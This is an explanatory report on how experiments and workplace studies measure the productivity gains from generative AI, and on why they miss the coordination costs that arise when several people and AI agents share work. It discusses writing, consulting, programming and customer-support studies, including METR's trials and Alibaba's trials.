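# What productivity studies of generative AI measure, and why they miss the cost of coordinating several people and AI agents

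## Tasks, productivity and the cost of coordinating work

Generative AI is software, best known through chatbots such as ChatGPT, that produces text, computer code, images and other material from instructions in ordinary language. Since 2023, economists and management researchers have run many studies of people given these tools at work, and most have found that the work goes faster. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the gains at roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in experiments inside working organisations.

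Most of these studies look at one person at a time, but a lot of work passes through several people and, increasingly, AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal on its own, using tools such as files, code or chat. For example, an agent asked to summarise last year's sales may find the spreadsheets, write a program to add up the figures and draft the text.

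Sharing work takes extra time, but few of the experiments could have measured it. Of the experiments del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, over 70% used simple, well-defined tasks. The reviewers graded each task on four criteria: the knowledge it requires, the clarity of its goal, its dependence on other tasks and the context a person needs to do it. A task counted as complex if it scored high on at least three, so even the experiments with complex tasks did not necessarily involve shared work.

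### From a task to a firm

In this report, a task is a bounded piece of work that one person does, such as drafting a press release or answering a customer's question. The International Labour Office (2007), in the resolution behind the international classification of occupations, defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform. A team's output is what its members make together, and a firm's output is what it sells.

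AI can change where one task ends and the next begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. If an AI system does the three middle steps in response to one request, and the data scientist checks only the finished draft, the human work falls to three steps: defining the question, checking the draft and presenting the report. A researcher who times "drafting the report" before and after the change may be timing writing in the first case and checking in the second.

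Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to produce it. The concepts page of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Office of Productivity and Technology defines labour productivity as output per hour worked. Both the output and the hours depend on the level at which they are measured.

| Level | Output | Hours that belong in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One finished piece of work, of a given quality | The time one person spends on it |
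| Job | Everything one person completes in a period | All of that person's working hours |
| Team | The finished joint product | The hours of everyone who contributed, including those who checked or corrected it |
| Firm | Goods and services sold to outsiders | The hours of everyone who works there |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labor productivity as output per hour. It counts the hours of all workers, including coffee breaks, paid travel between sites and time when a machine is down. For most industries, it counts as output only what leaves the industry, to avoid counting the same materials twice. If the same rule were applied to a single firm, a memo that one department writes for another would not count as output, however quickly it was written, but the hours spent writing and reading it would still count.

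Productivity figures for whole industries already include coordination costs, but don't show them separately. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note*, output per hour reflects the combined effect of the organisation of production, new technology, investment, managerial skill and several other influences. Task-level figures can isolate the effect of one AI tool quite cleanly, but only on the work the researcher timed.

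Percentages can also mislead. If a letter used to take ten minutes and now takes six, the time per letter has fallen by 40%, but output per hour has risen by 67%, from six letters to ten. Both percentages describe the same change, and headline writers often use them interchangeably.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a tool

People who choose to use an AI tool may have been faster or keener to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else tells us little about the tool. Researchers want to measure the treatment effect, which is the difference that access to the tool makes to an outcome. If a clerk would write 50 letters a week without the tool and 60 with it, the effect for that clerk is 10 letters a week. Nobody can observe the same clerk in the same week both with and without the tool, so researchers estimate an average effect by comparing groups.

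A randomised experiment assigns the tool by chance. A researcher might toss a coin for each of 200 clerks, give the tool to those who get heads, and compare the average number of letters written in the two groups. Because the toss doesn't depend on skill or motivation, the groups will be much alike in both if there are enough clerks, and a large gap in output is then hard to explain by anything except the tool.

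Firms often introduce software office by office rather than at random. Researchers can then estimate its effect with a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in a group that gets the tool and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that doesn't. If one office goes from 500 letters a week to 600 after getting the tool, while a similar office without it goes from 500 to 540, the estimated effect is 100 minus 40, or 60 letters a week. This method works only if the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which researchers can show is plausible but can't prove.

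Both designs estimate effects only on the outcome the researcher chose to record. Counting letters per clerk, for example, leaves out the time a supervisor spends reading them. In their usual form, both designs also assume that a clerk's output does not depend on whether other clerks have the tool, which is less likely to be true when clerks share work.

### What coordination costs consist of

Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston defined coordination in 1990 as "managing interdependencies between activities", a definition that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) apply to AI agents in *Teaming Up with AI*. Interdependence is the degree to which one participant's work depends on what the others do. Malone and Crowston had three sources of it in mind: one activity may need the output of another, two activities may use the same resource, or they may have to happen at related times.

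Coordination cost is the time spent and the errors made because people share work. Here it consists of informing others, waiting, reviewing, integrating, and repairing mismatches. Sociologists use a related term, "articulation work". *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of collaboration between scientists and AI agents, describes it as organising, assigning, sequencing, integrating and repairing interdependent tasks. The survey adds that this work is often invisible, which would make it hard to measure.

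Suppose three colleagues, each working with an AI agent, are preparing a joint report on a city's bus service. The first compiles the passenger figures, the second works out the costs, and the third writes the recommendations and assembles the report.

The first colleague decides to count a return journey as two trips. The other two need to be told, and so does each of their agents, because an agent without access to the conversation in the corridor has only its instructions and files to go on. Informing takes time for both the sender and the recipient. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025), a paper on people who work with robots, likewise includes in coordination costs both the effort of following and anticipating what others do and the effort of making one's own actions visible and predictable to them.

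The second colleague now has to wait. Her agent could calculate the cost per trip within minutes, but the passenger figures are not ready, because the first colleague wants to check them and has meetings until Thursday. If she has other work to do in the meantime, the wait delays delivery but adds no paid hours, so a study that records only hours would miss it.

Each colleague reviews what the agent has written before passing it on, and the third rereads everything because her name is on the cover. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect such reviewing to become a larger part of many jobs as workers hand tasks to agents and spend more of their time managing and monitoring. They also note that people who delegate to large groups of coding agents do not intend to check the result line by line. This saves reviewing time but risks more repair later.

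Integrating means turning three drafts into one document that covers the same years and uses the same terms throughout, and explains the fare system only once. Faster drafting can make this harder because there is more to fit together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which several people share a task and each works with agents. Its assumptions, which are not measurements, are that the effort of integration rises in proportion to the speed at which each person and their agents produce material, and that the effort of keeping people's intentions consistent rises with the number of pairs of people, from three pairs among three colleagues to fifteen among six.

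Finally, some figures don't match because the second colleague's agent has counted each return ticket as one trip, which doubles the cost per trip for those passengers. The third colleague's agent has already used that cost to draft a recommendation to close a route. Somebody has to find the source of the error, redo the costs and rewrite the recommendation, and most of those hours are spent on work that all three colleagues thought was finished.

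Several of these costs arise at a handoff, when one person or AI agent passes unfinished work to another. As Demirer and colleagues explain, the recipient has to learn what was done, why, and what state the work is in, and whoever hands it over has to put it into a form that somebody else can use. How hard this is depends on where the work is divided, since a signed-off specification is easy to pass on, but whoever receives a half-finished analysis has to reconstruct the previous person's thinking.

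Handoffs help explain how tasks are grouped into jobs. Professors wipe the board themselves, even though a university could pay someone else less to do it, because they would have to find that person in the middle of a lecture and explain what needs doing while the students wait.

AI can also reduce coordination by removing a handoff. If the first colleague and her agent can do the costs as well as the passenger figures, nobody needs to explain how to count a return journey. There is some evidence of this in software development, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that people who adopted AI shifted time from project management to programming.

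A hypothetical example shows how much the time saved can depend on coordination. Suppose three colleagues used to spend ten hours each on their own parts of a report and a combined ten hours on coordination, for a total of forty hours. AI then cuts the time for each part by 40%, reducing the total for the three parts from thirty hours to eighteen. If coordination still takes ten hours, the team saves 30% overall. If coordination grows to sixteen hours because there is more text to check and reconcile, the saving falls to 15%, and at 22 hours it disappears. If coordination shrinks to four hours, the team saves 45%, more than the 40% saved on the individual parts. A researcher who timed only the three parts would find a 40% saving in every case.

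### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

How much coordination a piece of work needs depends a good deal on how its parts are connected. In his classic 1967 account, *Organizations in Action*, the American organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) reprint his definitions in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*.

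Under pooled interdependence, the work of the separate parts is only added up. Thompson's example is a company whose branches in different towns never deal with one another, although the failure of one could endanger them all. Sequential interdependence runs in one direction, with each part handing its work to the next. For example, a plant that makes components must do its job properly before an assembly plant elsewhere can start. With reciprocal interdependence, the output of each part becomes an input for the others. An airline's operations and maintenance departments depend on each other in this way because aircraft go back and forth between them.

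The bus report could take any of these forms. If the colleagues write three separate chapters and put them in one binder, the work is pooled. If the costs depend on the passenger figures and the recommendations depend on the costs, the work is sequential. It becomes reciprocal once the colleagues notice that closing a route would change the number of passengers and therefore the costs, which may change the case for closing the route.

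Coordination costs generally rise from pooled to sequential to reciprocal work. Pooled work may need only common rules, such as a template for the chapters. Sequential work also needs a schedule. Reciprocal work needs what Thompson called mutual adjustment, in which people keep talking and revising as they work. According to Thompson's propositions, compiled in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organisations group positions "to minimize coordination costs", and they place reciprocally dependent positions close together before sequentially dependent ones.

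The ordering is a rule of thumb. Thompson was writing about branches, plants and departments, and later researchers applied his scheme to people within a team. Raveendran and colleagues also note mixed results from tests of a theory that builds partly on his ideas and treats coordination as a problem of processing information. Two people who adjust to each other across a desk will probably sometimes spend less time coordinating than two departments with a badly planned handoff.

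Ruth Wageman, who studied repair teams at Xerox in the 1990s, argued that managers can divide the same work so that people depend on one another more or less. An AI tool could have a similar effect if it lets one person take on steps that someone else used to do. Measuring only the change in each step's speed would then miss the change in how much people depend on one another.

The best-known productivity figures come from pooled work, in which people do their tasks separately. In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's 2023 writing experiment, people with ChatGPT finished their assigned documents in about 40% less time, and each of them wrote alone. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, mostly in conversations that one worker handled. These figures aren't wrong, but they are based on the individual worker's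 time. People now quote them as forecasts for teams and whole firms, where work is often sequential or reciprocal and other people's hours also have to be counted.

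## Experiments that time people on assigned tasks

The 40% figure for writing with ChatGPT comes from a timed experiment. In such experiments, researchers give people a defined task, randomly choose who may use an AI tool, time each person and have someone judge the work. Each finding reflects the model people had at the time, and the most quoted findings come from models now several generations old.

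### Writing with ChatGPT in early 2023

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The experiment ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each wrote two documents typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Each document was a 20- to 30-minute task.

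All participants wrote the first document without help from the researchers. Then a random half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it for the second. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an online text editor, so that both groups had the same extra step, but hardly any of them went on to use it. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 more for good work. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the documents from 1 to 7 without knowing which came from the ChatGPT group.

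On the second document, the control group took 27 minutes on average. People with access to ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, and their grades averaged 4.5 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the control group. That is a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much grades vary from person to person). About a fifth of the people offered ChatGPT did not use it, and 10 to 20% of the control group apparently did, so the effect of using it was probably somewhat larger.

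ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers. The correlation between writers' grades on the first and second documents was 0.41 in the control group but only 0.14 in the ChatGPT group. With ChatGPT, writers with low first grades gained one or two points, while writers with high first grades kept their grades. Both kinds of writer saved about ten minutes.

Most of this did not come from people and software working closely together. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and those who spent longer did not get better grades. Participants who used ChatGPT also scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output marked by the same graders. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this behaviour "passive pasting" and take it as a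 sign of automation rather than learning.

In an office, when an author has barely read a document, somebody else has to read it properly. In the experiment, only the graders did this. Three of them marked each document, making more than 2,500 readings in total, but Noy and Zhang used only the marks and did not count the graders' time. That was reasonable, since they wanted to know how ChatGPT affected the writer. But if a colleague had needed an extra 11 minutes to check each document written with ChatGPT, the two people together would have saved no time, and Noy and Zhang would still have found a 40% gain.

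Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks suited ChatGPT well. Each task could be described in a short, self-contained prompt, and the writers needed neither knowledge of a particular company or customer nor exactly correct facts. Although drafting took less than half an hour in the study, Noy and Zhang decided against including an open-ended research task because they judged that checking every claim in the answers could exceed their budget for graders.

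Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT at work in the previous week, compared with 18% of the control group. About a third of non-users said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their customers or products. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller direct gains in the real economy than in their experiment. They also write that their study of "isolated individual workers" does not address organisational questions.

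### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The consulting experiment used harder tasks and a better model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The journal article came out in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. After the consultants did a first task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

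About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through up to 18 small tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers chose these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. The control group took about 84 minutes to reach the last task, and the groups with GPT-4 reached it 19 to 23 minutes sooner, or roughly 25% faster. The GPT-4 groups also finished about 12% more tasks, and human graders scored their answers 30 to 34% higher.

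The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without much human guidance. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand in an average of 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 alone, 70.6% did so in 30.9 minutes. The consultants who had GPT-4 and the short course on using it were the fastest and the least accurate, with 60% choosing the right brand in 26.2 minutes.

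Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem about equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. Their evidence for tasks beyond the frontier is a single case, chosen because GPT-4 would struggle with it. A later model might solve that case easily, and they acknowledge that the frontier moves with each release. The experiment is better evidence that skilled people can fail to notice when a tool has misled them than of how often that happens.

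Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how clear, coherent and persuasive it was. The control group averaged 5.9, and using GPT-4 added between 1 and 1.5 points. Recommendations for the wrong brand also scored higher when people had used GPT-4. This may be the most worrying result for shared work, because a manager who receives a wrong recommendation that is well written has to find the mistake with fewer signs that anything is wrong.

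Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long such mistakes could take to fix before they cancelled the time saved. The consultants with GPT-4 and the course saved 11.5 minutes each, but about 24.5 more in every hundred gave a wrong answer. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes saved for every extra wrong answer, compared with about 49 for consultants with GPT-4 but no course. On this task, the tool saves time overall only if someone can catch and undo a bad recommendation in less than about 48 minutes. That may be possible if a colleague spots the problem the same afternoon, but it's much less likely once a client has begun to act on the advice.

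### Programmers on small and large projects

Studies of programmers found both the largest of the famous early gains and the best-known loss. In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues reported a test of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The version they tested was weaker than GPT-4. Programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time to write a small web server, so they worked more than twice as fast. This estimate is very uncertain, and Lijo gives a range of 21% to 89%.

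Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that most real programming is unlike this. The task was very basic and probably resembled much of the code AI companies had trained their models on. The participants could also see the automatic tests their program had to pass, so nobody had to read the code to decide whether it was good enough.

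Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR ran a trial on real projects instead. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each, and the same developers worked both with and without AI.

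On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The trial covered tools available from February to June 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

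The 19% estimate is quite uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. METR's 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. Lijo re-analysed the data with a method meant for small samples and got an interval that just includes no effect. METR looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI. METR warns against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have helped.

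The gap between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss, and it also appears on much smaller tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 simple tasks, in which AI slowed people down on five. One of the five was naming the colour made by mixing black and white, where typing the question presumably takes longer than answering it. AI reduced mental effort on 17 of the tasks, and people may mistake less effort for less time. This is a reason for anyone interested in coordination to be cautious about surveys, which often ask people how much time AI saves them and sometimes how much it saves their team.

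### Whether METR counted the reviewers

The METR trial came closer to shared work than the writing and consulting experiments did. When developers finished a task, they submitted a pull request, a proposed change to shared software that is reviewed before it joins the main code. Another developer usually reviewed it and asked for changes. The developers who submitted the pull requests then reported how long they had worked on each task before the review and how long after it.

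The 19% includes some coordination time, because it counts the time developers spent on changes that a reviewer requested. It leaves out the reviewer's own time and, since the developers reported hours of work, any days that a pull request sat in a queue. Becker and colleagues point out that the trial also did not cover the time these developers spend reviewing other people's pull requests or discussing designs.

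Two details in the data suggest that reviewers' time could matter. Lijo found that authors spent an average of 14.9 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not, though the difference could easily be chance, and Becker and colleagues call it minor. They also report that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time with AI. The extra lines may have made review easier if they were tests and explanations, or just given reviewers more to read if they were padding. Nobody timed the reviewers, so the effect on the project as a whole could be better or worse than 19%.

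The screen recordings show a little of the time and effort it takes to work with an AI tool. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor. With AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Coordination between colleagues involves some of the same activities, but here the measured task times included them because the person being timed did them.

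### Why the repeat was hard to read

In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025. This trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

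METR believes that developers probably got more of a speedup from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much more. The data don't establish that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up within a year, because both confidence intervals include no effect. A more serious problem was which developers and tasks ended up in the trial.

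Participants had to give up AI on about half of their tasks, and a growing number of developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some of them. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it, so the experiment left out tasks on which AI would have saved 90% of the time. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

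Randomisation makes the two groups comparable only for the tasks that people submit. If the trial misses the tasks on which AI helps most, the estimate will be too low. METR thinks this probably happened, but nobody knows how large the error is. The first trial gives good reason to distrust self-reported gains, including any very large ones reported by developers who stayed away.

Agents also made tasks harder to time. Developers often turned to an unrelated task while an agent worked, and some found it hard to say afterwards how long either had taken. If an agent runs for half an hour while the developer fixes another bug, counting that half hour towards the agent's task makes the agent look slow. Leaving it out may also leave out the time the developer spent remembering where things stood and checking the agent's work. Output per hour on one task is much less clear when a person is supervising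 several agents than when they do one task at a time.

METR is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials that allow each developer to use AI for every task or for none, and a return to researcher-assigned tasks. Assigning tasks would stop developers from withholding the tasks they most want AI for, but it would also bring back much of the artificiality that METR had tried to avoid. Records from whole projects, which a later section covers, are better evidence of the effects of newer coding agents.

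### How far the headline range can be trusted

Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, review studies of writing, customer support, software, accounting, law and translation, and report cuts in task time of 15% to more than 50%. This range gives a fair impression of the published gains but combines different measures. The 15% result for customer support is an increase in problems solved per hour, which is equivalent to about 13% less time per problem. One software result is a 26% rise in tasks completed per week, and one result for law students is a 50 to 130% increase in speed. METR's slowdown falls outside the range.

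The results also come from several generations of tools. Fruits and Stout describe a 2024 trial by Ali Merali in which 300 professional translators worked with models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training cut the translators' time by 12.3% and improved the quality of their work. By the time Noy and Zhang's paper appeared, some versions of ChatGPT could search the internet, which the one in their experiment could not. It makes little sense to quote 40%, or METR's 19%, as the effect of AI today, because each is a historical measurement of particular tools. Knowing what each experiment counted will stay useful for longer than the figures themselves.

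| Experiment | Tool | Time counted | Time left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, January to February 2023 | The writer's | Graders' time, and that of any colleague who would check or use the document |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, version of April 2023 | The consultant's | Graders' time, and that of anyone who would have to catch a wrong recommendation |
| Peng and colleagues | An early GitHub Copilot, reported in 2023 | The programmer's | That of anyone who would review or maintain the code |
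| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February to June 2025 | The developer's, including changes after review | Reviewers' reading time, and days spent in the queue |
| METR | AI tools from August 2025 on, including agents | The developer's, as far as people could separate overlapping tasks | Reviewers' reading time |

### Where the clock stops

These experiments give strong evidence of cause and effect on a bounded task, which few other studies in this field can match. The METR trial is useful for the same reason. Without it, the developers' own estimates would have looked like evidence of a 20% gain.

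Researchers usually stop timing when one person hands in the work, but reviewing it can also take a long time. GDPval, a test of tasks from professional jobs that OpenAI introduced in 2025, is a rare case with figures for both steps. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade one, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes. OpenAI's announcement described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than the experts. Lijo uses the grading time to estimate how long a review would take, and calculates that the whole process could then be at most 3.6 times faster. If the expert also has to redo every draft that falls short of the expert's own work, as 61% did in GDPval, the process is only 1.12 times faster. The true figure is probably in between, because many poor drafts need only repairs. The graders in Noy and Zhang's experiment did a similar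 job, but nobody has published the corresponding calculation for them.

It is also hard to tell from an average time how much of a person's effort went into the task and how much into dealing with the tool. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) examined sessions in which a person and an AI system worked together, for example to plan a trip. They measured effort by the amount of text, and gave the AI's text half the weight of the person's because reading is quicker than writing. Among travel plans in the top quality band, the session with the most text had about 70 times as much as the one with the least. In the more productive sessions, the AI tended to ask its questions early, while in the less productive ones the person spent more effort on explaining again and correcting. The amount of text doesn't measure time directly, and for some tasks longer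 conversations were associated with better work.

These designs also could not detect savings when AI removes a handoff between colleagues. Noy and Zhang's participants included marketers and data analysts, but each wrote alone, so there were no requests from marketers to analysts that ChatGPT could make unnecessary.

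## Studies of AI tools introduced in real workplaces

When a firm gives an AI tool to its own staff, researchers can use the firm's records to follow people for months as they do their ordinary jobs, instead of inventing tasks for them. The 15% figure for customer support comes from the best-known study of this kind.

### An assistant that suggests replies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large company that sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat, from lost passwords to payroll taxes. The average chat lasts about 40 minutes, and workers spend much of that time working out what is wrong. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers from September 2019 to June 2021, and 1,636 of those workers used the AI tool for part of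 that period.

The tool ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT family, two years before ChatGPT came out. The tool's developer had trained the model further on past support chats, labeled with how long each one took, whether the worker solved the problem and whether the company rated that worker a top performer. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. The suggestions were visible only to the worker, who could send, edit or ignore them. Workers followed 38% of them on average.

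The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, after a small pilot. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran the sessions, both with other full-time duties, and they kept the groups small. The company had also paid for a limited number of licences, and a new person could join only when someone with a licence left. Managers decided who went to which session and avoided sending a whole team at once, because customers would have waited much longer for an answer.

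People on the same team got the tool at different times. On average, 5% of a team's active workers had it in October 2020, and about 70% had it by January 2021.

### The regression

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered timing for a difference-in-differences comparison, in the form of a regression:

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the outcome for worker *i* in month *t*, such as the number of problems solved per hour. δₜ covers anything that affects everybody in a given month, such as the tax season, and αᵢ covers lasting differences between workers. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker has the tool that month and 0 if not. Xᵢₜ is the number of months the worker has been in the job, included because new workers improve quickly with or without AI, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained. β, the number of interest, is the estimated effect of having the tool.

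Before getting the tool, workers who later received it were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the tool raised output by 0.47 problems an hour when they adjusted only for month and location. The estimate fell to 0.30 when they also adjusted for differences between workers and for experience.

### What changed for the worker

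Workers solved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% rise on the earlier average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, a fall of 8.5%. Shorter chats alone would have let each worker finish about 9% more chats per hour, but the actual rise was about 15% because workers also handled more chats at the same time. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

Novices gained the most from the tool. Workers in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour with it, while those with over a year's experience gained almost nothing. The least skilled fifth of workers became 36% more productive. The most skilled fifth were no more productive, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers.

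The estimated 15% gain depends on the statistical method used. Four newer methods, designed for cases where people get a tool at different times, give gains of 0.22 to 0.58 problems an hour, or about 11 to 29%. Most of these estimates are above 15%.

A further check addresses the concern that managers chose who got the tool and when. In the August 2020 pilot, the company gave the tool to a random half of about 50 workers. The researchers could identify 22 workers who received it but could not identify the control group, so they compared the 22 with all colleagues who did not yet have the tool. The gain was 0.20 problems solved an hour. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the workers in the pilot may have differed from everyone else.

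The other check predicts when each worker got the tool from the date their team first got it, which depends less on which individuals a manager chose. The estimated gain is 0.55 problems an hour, nearly twice the main figure. The effects on chat length and chats per hour are almost the same, but the share of problems solved rises by 7.4 percentage points instead of 1.3. One possible reason is that early users passed on useful answers to teammates who were still waiting for the tool. With this method, any improvement across the team after its first member gets the tool is counted as an effect of the tool. Teams that started early may also have been improving for other reasons.

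### A job with little to coordinate

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the support workers "work individually and the quality of their output does not directly affect others". Each chat goes to whoever is free, and that person usually handles it to the end. The company's output is close to the sum of what its workers do separately, an arrangement called pooled interdependence.

This makes the estimate cleaner, because the number of problems a worker solves is a fair measure of their contribution and a colleague's new tool does little to change it. It also makes the estimate harder to apply to joint work. In the bus report, a faster first draft could have left the other two colleagues with more to check and reconcile. Support workers had almost no such work before the tool arrived, so the study could not have found that the tool increased it.

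Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours from the workers who answer chats. An estimate for the whole team would also need to count the hours of supervisors and trainers.

### Supervisors, trainers and top performers

The study has some evidence on these other people. Customers who lose confidence in a support worker often ask for a supervisor, and they did so less often when the worker had the tool. The share of chats with such a request fell by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 3.8%, a drop of almost a quarter. The paper's text also mentions a baseline of about 6%, which would make the drop closer to 15%. The study has no data on how many chats supervisors took over.

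This saves coordination, because each takeover requires another person to read the chat and pick up the problem. The saving is probably small next to the time saved by shorter chats. Even if every avoided request had taken a supervisor half an hour, avoiding them would save about 26 minutes per hundred chats, while the chats themselves became about 370 minutes shorter in total.

Workers with the tool were also less likely to leave. Among those with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving was about 10 percentage points lower than the baseline of 25%. By industry estimates, each departure costs a support centre $10,000 to $20,000, presumably including the time other people spend training a replacement. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on productivity, because a worker leaves only once and the researchers could not compare the same person with and without the tool. Managers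 may also have given licences to people they expected to stay.

The tool also seems to have spread the habits of the best workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the similarity between chats by the most skilled and least skilled workers, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in meaning. The score was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. They call this only suggestive, since the customers' questions may also have changed. Outages provide better evidence that workers learned something. Workers who had used the tool for several months finished chats faster during outages than they had before they got it, although the estimates are noisy.

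Such habits normally spread through managers, who met each worker for feedback once a week. One industry report found that the average supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker performers. If the tool took over some of this coaching, the saving in supervisors' time could be much larger than the saving from fewer complaints, but the researchers had no record of how supervisors spent their time.

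The tool learned from the top workers' chats. These workers came to follow its suggestions more often, even though their own results got slightly worse. If they write fewer original answers, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of a decline in original answers during the study. Still, the tool made novices depend on the quality of other people's work in a new way.

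### Newer trials at Alibaba

The 15% does not necessarily apply to other support departments. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial in early 2024 at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 fairly new support workers, who also worked independently of one another. Access to the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%. Workers used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, and using it shortened chats by an estimated 4.1%. The chats averaged less than eight minutes and followed standard procedures, so there was probably less time to save.

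Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Repeat contacts increased among the fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings, which meant extra work that chat length alone would not have shown. Repeat contacts matter for coordination because a different person may deal with the problem the next time.

In August 2024, Alibaba tested a setup closer to shared work, in which an AI agent talked to customers itself while a support worker supervised. The company randomly assigned 647 workers to work with or without the AI agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial. The AI agent could take only standard questions, about 6% of all chats. Monitoring software alerted the worker if the AI agent got stuck or the customer became annoyed, and the worker then took over.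 Workers could also step in on their own initiative.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI agent's chats | Length compared with similar chats handled by a person | Customer rating, in points out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change |
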